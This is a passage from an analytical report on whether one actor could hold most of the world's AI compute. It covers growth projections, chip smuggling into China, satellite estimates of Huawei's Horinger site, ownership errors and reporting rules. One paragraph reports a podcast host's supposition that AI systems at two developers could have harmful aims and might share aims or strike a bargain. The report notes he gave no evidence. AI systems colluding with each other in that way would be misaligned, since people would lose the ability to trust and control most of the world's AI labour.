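
*s* × (*a*/*G*)^*t*

after *t* years. The share reaches one half when

*t* = log(0.5/*s*) / log(*a*/*G*)

With *s* = 0.2, *a* = 4 and *G* = 3, that takes 3.2 years.

If compute in the rest of the world, rather than the world total, triples each year, the ratio of the actor's compute to everyone else's grows by a third each year. That ratio starts at 20 to 80, or one quarter, and has to reach 1, which takes log 4 / log(4/3), or 4.8 years.

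| Years from the start | Share if the world total triples | Share if the rest of the world triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 37% |
| 4 | 63% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% |

In the middle column, chipmakers produce a fixed number of chips, so every extra chip for the leaders leaves one fewer for everyone else. Everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year, but only twofold in the year that begins when the leaders reach half. The rule breaks down during the sixth year because the leaders would need more chips than exist. In the right-hand column, everyone else's compute still triples, and chipmakers produce additional chips to supply the leaders' extra growth. The world total grows 3.2-fold in the first year and would have to grow 3.5-fold in the year that begins when the leaders reach half.

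How quickly chipmakers can respond to demand determines which column is closer to reality. The podcast's host argued that they have a strong incentive to respond. He estimated that about $6 billion spent on factories makes it possible to produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that five years of those chips could bring in over $1 trillion of revenue. Patel agreed in principle but thought suppliers would be slow to recognise this. The most advanced factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines in 2030, and doesn't expect a crash programme to expand the whole chain before 2029. The middle column is therefore probably the better guide to the next few years.

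Newer figures give a wide range of answers. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling annually and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but only 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the two companies' combined share would rise from 20 per cent to half in 2.1 years if their compute quadrupled annually, or in 6.4 years if it tripled.

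Spending is also an imperfect guide to compute. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so tripled spending would normally buy more than three times the compute. But Epoch wrote in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent so far that year, which would cancel most of that gain for a company renting new capacity.

### Installed stock and new supply

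A growth rate says little about where a share will end up, because no company can outgrow the world total for ever. A more useful question is what fraction of new supply the actor takes. Let the world's stock be 1 at the start, with *s* of it in the actor's hands. After *t* years the stock is *G*^*t*, so chipmakers have added *G*^*t* − 1. If the actor has taken a constant fraction *f* of the additions, and nobody has retired any chips, its share is

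(*s* + *f*(*G*^*t* − 1)) / *G*^*t* = *f* − (*f* − *s*)/*G*^*t*

The gap between *s* and *f* shrinks by a factor of *G* each year. With *s* = 0.2, *f* = 0.7 and *G* = 3, the share is 53 per cent after one year and 64 per cent after two. It approaches 70 per cent but never exceeds it. The table shows how long an actor starting from 20 per cent takes to pass 50 per cent.

| Fraction of new supply taken | Total triples yearly | Total doubles yearly | Total grows 20% yearly |
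|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Never | Never |
| 55% | 21 months | 2.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 60% | 15 months | 2 years | 7.6 years |
| 70% | 10 months | 16 months | 5 years |
| 80% | 8 months | 1 year | 3.8 years |

When the total triples every year, two thirds of the chips in use at the end of a year are less than a year old, so who held most of the older ones matters little. Retiring old chips would make past holdings matter even less. But in a slow-growing industry, an actor could acquire 70 per cent of new capacity for four years and still hold a minority of the total.

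The leaders' share of new supply therefore gives an earlier warning than their share of the stock. In Epoch AI's illustration, the leaders take 30 per cent of the first year's additions, 40 per cent of the second's and 53 per cent of the third's. The first two figures are very close to Patel's for 2026 and 2027. The leaders' share of the stock passes half about two months into the fourth year. Annual figures for new supply would give only about two months' notice of this, and quarterly figures about eight, less any delay in publication.

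Shares of new supply also vary more, because one large delivery can distort a quarter's figures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU compute from one quarter to the next. A regulator would probably want to see a share above half for several quarters before acting, which would use up much of the extra notice.

The two measures also describe different kinds of power. An actor's stock of compute determines how many AI workers it can run today. An actor that takes most of the new supply while chips are scarce can slow its rivals' growth, even before it holds a majority of the stock.

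An actor can lose a majority as quickly as it gained one. Suppose an actor holds 60 per cent of the world's AI compute and its share of new supply falls to 30 per cent. If the world total triples every year, the actor loses its majority in a little over four months. If the total grows by 20 per cent a year, the actor keeps its majority for 2.2 years. If the actor received no new chips, it would lose its majority in two months at the faster growth rate and in one year at the slower rate.

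Bogaart and colleagues estimate that quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth does slow, whoever holds a majority at that point will be much harder to dislodge than a majority holder would be today.

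A majority that depends on rented compute can also be lost when contracts end. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) finds $213.8 billion of commitments in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry rights to terminate. Separately, either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, the first of them from January 2027. At full delivery the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, which at SpaceX's prices would pay for 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts. Anthropic expected to have about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so a higher bidder could take a substantial part of its compute within months.

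Most of Anthropic's other contracts are firmer. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can still leave the largest if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. The 89 per cent in the title is the two companies' share of the signed contracts on the outlet's list. It greatly overstates their share of future compute, because Google and Meta don't need contracts to use data centres they build for themselves.

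### What the projection requires in 2028

Patel expects the two companies to take at most half of new compute supply through 2027. Since they started with well under half of the world's existing compute, they cannot have a majority by the end of that year. They can reach one by the end of 2028 only if they take more than half of the new supply that year.

How much more depends on the weight given to old and new chips. A count in gigawatts treats them alike, although new chips do more computation per watt. The table assumes that the two companies take 30 per cent of the additions in 2026 and 45 per cent in 2027, and treats everything installed before 2026 as one year older than the 2026 chips. It uses two starting points because estimates of the world total differ. Epoch AI's data imply at least 17 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Patel agreed with his host that the total would exceed 200 gigawatts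 by the end of 2028, which implies over 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

| Work per watt, each year's new chips compared with the last | Part of 2028 supply needed, starting from 17 GW | Starting from 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 70% | 93% |
| 1.3 times | 61% | 72% |
| 2 times | 55% | 58% |

The middle row roughly fits peak 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100e. By that measure, a server with GB200 chips does about 1.75 times as much per watt as one with the previous generation. The bottom row fits Patel's claim that the latest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as those of two years earlier. His claim may be a better guide to running AI agents than peak operations are, since the world's capacity to run them has grown much faster than its raw compute. So the projection is least demanding on the measure closest to a count of AI workers.

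The companies' plans, as far as outsiders know them, fall well short of even the bottom row. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. It told investors in a memo that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

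If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and then grew in a straight line to 30, the two companies together would have 21.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and about 33 a year later. Patel's figures imply 32 to 37 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The 33 gigawatts at the end of 2028 would be 20 per cent of the world total of 167 gigawatts of power (the 17 at the start plus Patel's 150 of additions). The companies' share of compute would be somewhat higher if their chips were newer than average, but still far below half.

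These plans may well grow. OpenAI's memo estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's later path is above both ranges. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look small, but Anthropic also signed several large contracts during 2026. The trend Patel describes is real, but the end of 2028 looks too early for the majority he expects, because the two companies' combined plans for that year would have to more than double.

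### What could slow the leaders down

As the leaders' share of world compute rises, they need a larger fraction of new chips to keep growing at the same rate. If world compute triples while a company quadruples its own, the company needs a fraction of the new supply equal to one and a half times its starting share. If it starts with 20 per cent of world compute, it needs 30 per cent of the new chips. If it starts with half, it needs 75 per cent. At two thirds it needs all of them, so a company that starts with more than that cannot quadruple its compute while the world total only triples.

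The leaders could then keep up their pace only if the whole industry built more. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth, annual investment in AI data centres and chips would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. It suggests investment might be $1 trillion in 2027, about 1 per cent of the world economy. Three doublings later it would be $8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute would grow no faster than the world's. Models would still improve, since even flat investment adds chips to the stock each year.

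Money may run short before that. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so Patel's 70 gigawatts in 2028 would cost nearly $2.9 trillion. He projects that capital spending by the five hyperscalers will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their operating cash flow for the first time. He also forecasts slower growth in the United States than Patel does, with 183 gigawatts completed by 2032. Patel's additions would reach that total by early 2030 if 70 per cent of them continued to be American.

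Patel expects the industry to borrow about $5 trillion of the $11 trillion it invests from 2024 to 2029, and thinks this will push up interest rates. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. Both could be right, because if credit became expensive, developers with high revenue could still pay for it while weaker ones dropped out, and the leaders' share of a smaller total could rise.

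The same distinction applies to the other obstacles Patel names. Some, such as the limits on new data centres in several American states, slow everyone and need not reduce the leaders' share. Others mainly affect the leaders. In August he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models for safety reasons. A developer that cannot sell its best model earns less per megawatt, so it is less able to outbid others. This obstacle has since eased somewhat, because OpenAI has released its Astra model and Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

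Price is another obstacle that mainly affects the leaders. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70 per cent of new supply, and that companies like Google, Meta and Amazon might not sell even then. Chip and memory makers would also raise their prices once they saw what buyers could afford. A rival might pay as much as the two leaders. Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, considers it realistic that Microsoft would rent 3 gigawatts from SpaceX at $50 billion per gigawatt a year, or $50 million per megawatt. Microsoft now provides much of its capacity to OpenAI for about $14 million per megawatt, so it has good reason to find more profitable uses for its data centres.

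Construction delays can also slow OpenAI and Anthropic, because both depend on very large sites. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lagged. Small sites can help in the meantime but can't replace the large ones, because the 9 gigawatts that Patel expects the two companies to add in 2026 would take 300 sites of 30 megawatts each.

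### Whether two rivals count as one actor

Even if Patel is right, no single company would have a majority. If the two companies split their 52 per cent equally, each would have 26 per cent, about the same as Google's share by ownership at the end of 2025. With an equal split, neither could have more than half, even if together they used every AI chip in the world. If one had 60 per cent of their joint compute, it would pass half of the world total only when their combined share reached 83 per cent.

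Adding up rivals' shares can also produce a majority in almost any industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together already own about 55 per cent of the world's AI compute, but few people regard them as a single power. A combined share is a warning sign only when something allows the companies to act together, and what would allow that depends on the danger in question.

The fear that one actor could command more AI workers than everyone else would apply to the two companies only if they put their chips under single control. A merger, a joint project or a government order covering both would do this. Two companies could agree on a joint project far more easily than all their rivals could agree on a response, so an announcement that they were pooling compute would matter much more than their combined share passing 50 per cent. At present they are competing. OpenAI told investors in its memo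 that Anthropic was on "a meaningfully smaller curve", and both companies are bidding for the same scarce chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't need to be under joint command to raise the fear that an owner or developer will refuse service, because they only have to make the same decision. If both stopped serving a country because of a government order, or because each judged its customers too risky, those customers would have to look for replacements in the other 48 per cent of compute. Germany's presumption of joint dominance, which companies can rebut by showing that they compete, suits this case fairly well. A compute regulator could similarly ask whether a customer turned away by one developer can usually buy from the other.

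The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised another possibility, in which the companies remain rivals but their AI systems behave alike. He estimated that the effective number of AI workers at the leading developers grows about tenfold a year, so OpenAI might go from 10 million in 2026 to a billion in 2028. He argued that if such systems had harmful aims and most of the world's AI labour ran at two companies, most of the world's minds would be untrustworthy. But the two groups of AIs would count as one actor only if they also shared aims or struck a bargain. Similar training methods might make that more likely, but the host gave no evidence that it would happen.

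The majority would also be of compute used rather than owned. Both developers are beginning to acquire their own chips, but they still rent nearly all of their compute from several companies. Any of these companies could hinder a plan to misuse the compute on a large scale by shutting off the part it supplies.

Patel's count also includes chips that Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for Amazon's own cloud customers, and Epoch AI cautions that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. If the two companies had a combined share of 52 per cent and a tenth of that compute were on such chips, they could together direct only 47 per cent of the world total.

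## Smuggled chips and Huawei data centres: how a majority could be crossed unnoticed

The Nvidia chips smuggled into China and the Chinese chips in Huawei's data centres are especially hard to count. Neither group is large enough to overturn the American majority. But ordinary errors in counting everyone else's chips could hide the fact that a company had just passed half of the world's AI compute.

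### Chips smuggled into China

In a working paper for the think tank CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and puts the total at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calculates the total in two ways, because smugglers have to divert chips from a legitimate supply chain and then sell them in China.

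The first calculation starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted. About half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

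The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. This gives about 700,000 chips. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on quantities that nobody has observed. Averaging them narrows the combined range without improving the evidence.

Trade records suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. It says that more than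 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but much of its evidence is private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

If the 1.5 gigawatts includes servers and networking, it would power about a million H100s or 720,000 GB200s, which is between 1 and 1.8 million H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, but that allows only 1,000 watts per chip, which is too little for a modern chip and its share of the server.

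These chips matter far more to China's total than to the world's. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they make up about a third of all Chinese compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and those Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of it. The newsletter ChinaTalk counted smuggled, legal, domestic and rented chips and reached 2.7 million H100e, about 14 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A colleague who estimated demand, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, got 2.8 million but admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the close match gives the first figure only mild support.

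Epoch AI's world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them. Finding them would change which country they are credited to, but not the total. If smuggled chips amounted to 1.6 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, and all of them had been wrongly credited to the United States, correcting the mistake would lower the American share from 72 to 64 per cent.

### What satellites showed at Horinger

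Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to estimate how much compute it holds.

Cottier and Bye first examined the roofs. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so the researchers excluded that zone, which left four buildings. From the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, they worked out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power its computers could draw. The total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts.

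The researchers then checked which buildings were running. In some images, the cooling tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning. Another image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. Three buildings showed signs of operation, and the researchers expected the fourth to start in December 2026.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier, and that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a rate that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* takes from reports on the surrounding development zone. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, drawing 170 megawatts. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the estimate for the campus was about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

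The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions about racks and chips. If every rack were full, it would rise to 107,000 H100e. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia chips like those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the campus would have about 147,000 H100e, just above the top of the range. Smuggled chips could therefore make a site much more powerful without any change to its roof.

Even so, Horinger has only about 7 per cent as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2, and 0.4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

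China would need far more hidden chips than this for a secret majority. Suppose it has 2 million of the 20 million H100e in the count. To reach half, it would need another 16 million uncounted H100e, because hidden chips also raise the world total: (2 + 16) / (20 + 16) = 50 per cent. That is about 200 campuses the size of Horinger, drawing 34 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of China's data centres of every kind at a little over 24 gigawatts.

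Huawei could not have supplied the chips either. It had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the specialised memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. In Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China, the United States still has three times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese companies can use.

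### Errors in the ownership estimates

For a company with close to half of the world's AI compute, ordinary accounting problems could matter more than smuggling or Huawei's data centres, which attract the most attention. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, about 12.5 per cent of those sold, but it never confirmed that it had.

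Epoch AI instead uses estimates of Nvidia's revenue by customer from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. The two sets of estimates look very similar, partly because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's figures to match Bloomberg's total. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to Amazon and the same to Google, and considers 5 or 15 per cent unlikely for either. An error of three percentage points would change either company's share of world compute by at most two points. The split of AMD's much smaller sales is even less certain, since Meta might have bought anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent of AMD's main AI chips.

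About a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or roughly a sixth of the world's AI compute, falls into a category called "Other". This category consists largely of neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, and government-backed projects. Even if Google secretly owned every chip in the category, it would have only about 42 per cent of the world total.

Private leases don't affect a count by owner. Joint ventures are harder to assign. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. If the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up less than 3 per cent of it, so retiring them all would barely change anyone's share.

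Epoch AI reports most of its estimates as a median with a 90 per cent range. The widths vary greatly.

| Estimate | Median | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 (CNAS) | About 140,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 | 45 |
| Compute smuggled through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 H100e | 36,000–141,000 | 3.9 |
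| CoreWeave's chips, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 852,000 H100e | 811,000–866,000 | 1.1 |

CoreWeave's range is narrow because the company publishes its power capacity every quarter. An owner's share can also be more certain than its number of chips. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales by a tenth, it has overestimated most owners' chip counts by a similar proportion, and their shares hardly change.

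### Why the hyperscalers have both two thirds and 71 per cent

In 2026 Epoch AI published two figures for the share of world compute that the five hyperscalers owned. A post in its newsletter gave about two thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Its data page gives 71 per cent, up from 63.

The gap between the two published shares probably comes from a correction that Epoch AI recorded on 15 April 2026. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 per cent. The five companies' 14.25 million H100e are 68 per cent of the original 21 million but 71 per cent of the corrected 20 million. The same correction raises the early 2024 share from 60 to 63 per cent. Epoch AI does not connect the correction to the two shares, but the arithmetic fits both dates, and the two pages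 do not appear to use different methods.

The mistake moved the hyperscalers' combined share by more than 3 percentage points without changing the number of chips they owned. A similar mistake could easily make a company with 48 per cent appear to have a majority.

### How a published minority can already be a majority

Suppose a published estimate gives a company 45 per cent of world compute, with a standard error of 5 points, meaning the estimate would fall within 5 points of the truth about two times in three. Half of world compute is one standard error above that estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the company's true share is above half.

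The age of the estimate can matter even more. If the company's share grows by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's example of two leading developers, a figure of 45 per cent that is two quarters old has already become

45% × (4/3)^½ = 52%

After a full year it would be 60 per cent. Installation delays can add to the error.

The two problems make each other worse. At this rate of growth, a company with half of the world's compute today had 43.3 per cent two quarters ago. The table shows the chance that a company's present share is above half, again assuming a standard error of 5 percentage points in the published figure.

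| Published share | Chance of a majority if the figure is current | Chance if it is two quarters old |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 25% |
| 45% | 16% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |

### Where an actor could hide its compute

A majority could go unnoticed in this way even if nobody concealed anything, but an actor that wanted to hide one would probably start by leasing compute. The five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 38 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and nobody has published a full list of who used the rest. A developer could rent from dozens of neoclouds through affiliated companies, and a count by owner would attribute all of those chips to the neoclouds. Microsoft already rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so there can be several contracts between a chip's owner and its user.

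Subsidiaries and front companies can also hide ownership. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, though no court has established this.

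Front companies can also deceive a chip manufacturer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used one to obtain from TSMC about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. RAND estimates their combined computing power at roughly a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Undisclosed sites are a particular problem in China. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the country's biggest data-centre tenant files no annual report with US regulators, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

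Hiding a majority of ownership would still be difficult. "Other" accounts for only about a sixth of the world's compute, so an actor would need to own about a third openly before hidden chips in that category could take it past half. No company owned that much at the end of 2025. A hidden majority of use is easier to imagine, because the share of compute not assigned to any user is much larger.

### What would reveal it

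Electricity use is the hardest thing to hide. Half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 needed about 8.5 gigawatts for its servers and networking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the power demand of a one-gigawatt site to that of around a million American homes. Grid operators would notice demand on this scale, but electricity meters don't record what type of chip is running or who the tenant is. An actor could also spread its chips over hundreds of smaller sites or generate its own power.

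Satellite images can help show whether a known site is running. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check where public information is incomplete. But observers must first know where to look, and Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, outside databases and social media, so it could miss a site that nobody has mentioned.

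Customs records can expose chips that pass through a third country, as they did for Malaysia. But some mismatches between two countries' records are innocent. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. Ordinary servers also fall under the same customs category as AI servers. Nanos and colleagues suspect that the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia contain AI chips, mainly because they cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones.

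A few companies design nearly all AI chips, so their total sales limit how many chips anyone can hide. However, the first buyer is often a server assembler, and sales records may not show where the chips go next. Investigators can sometimes find out. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a server rack with Nvidia's GB300 chips from a Chinese data centre back to the manufacturer Gigabyte. Such racks typically hold 72 chips, so tracing individual racks is not a practical way to count millions of chips.

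Of these methods, only reporting rules could reveal tenants directly. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies with American parents are exempt from this export requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule should make hidden Chinese leases riskier, but it would not expose an American developer that rented half the world's compute from American landlords.

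Information also has to reach someone willing to act on it. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch, and had stalled the listing for months.

### An earlier alarm and its price

A regulator could allow for errors and delays by setting its alarm well below one half. If its figures were two quarters old with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and it wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing a majority, it would set the alarm at a published share of 35 per cent, according to the table.

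This would cause many false alarms. A company with a steady 30 per cent share would set off the alarm about 16 per cent of the time, and one with a steady 40 per cent share about 84 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable if the alarm only triggers an audit, since the cost-based rule from competition law justifies cheap measures even at low probabilities. It would be hard to justify breaking up a company on the same evidence.

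Publishing ranges would take almost no effort and would show readers when an estimate is too uncertain to establish whether anyone holds a majority. But a company could quote the bottom of the range in its defence while its critics quoted the top. A regulator would still need to decide in advance how probable a majority must be before it intervenes. It would probably find "45 per cent, with a one in six chance of a majority" more useful than "35 to 55 per cent".

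Mandatory reporting would do more, because it could reduce both the error and the delay. Suppose chipmakers and cloud companies had to report owners and tenants every quarter, and this cut the standard error to 2 points and the delay to one quarter. The alarm could then be raised to about 43 per cent with the same 5 per cent risk of missing a majority. The company with a steady 40 per cent would set it off about 5 per cent of the time instead of 84 per cent.

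The reports would need audits, since a company might understate its share to avoid regulation or exaggerate it for publicity, as Qubic apparently did with its hashrate. Smugglers would not file reports at all. Companies would also have to disclose commercial secrets, and a central list of tenants and sites would be a valuable target for spies.

Stricter controls can hurt lawful customers too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. A reporting requirement without export licences should be much less disruptive. It would also suit the majority threshold better, because a regulator looking for a hidden majority needs to know who uses the chips in every country, including the United States.
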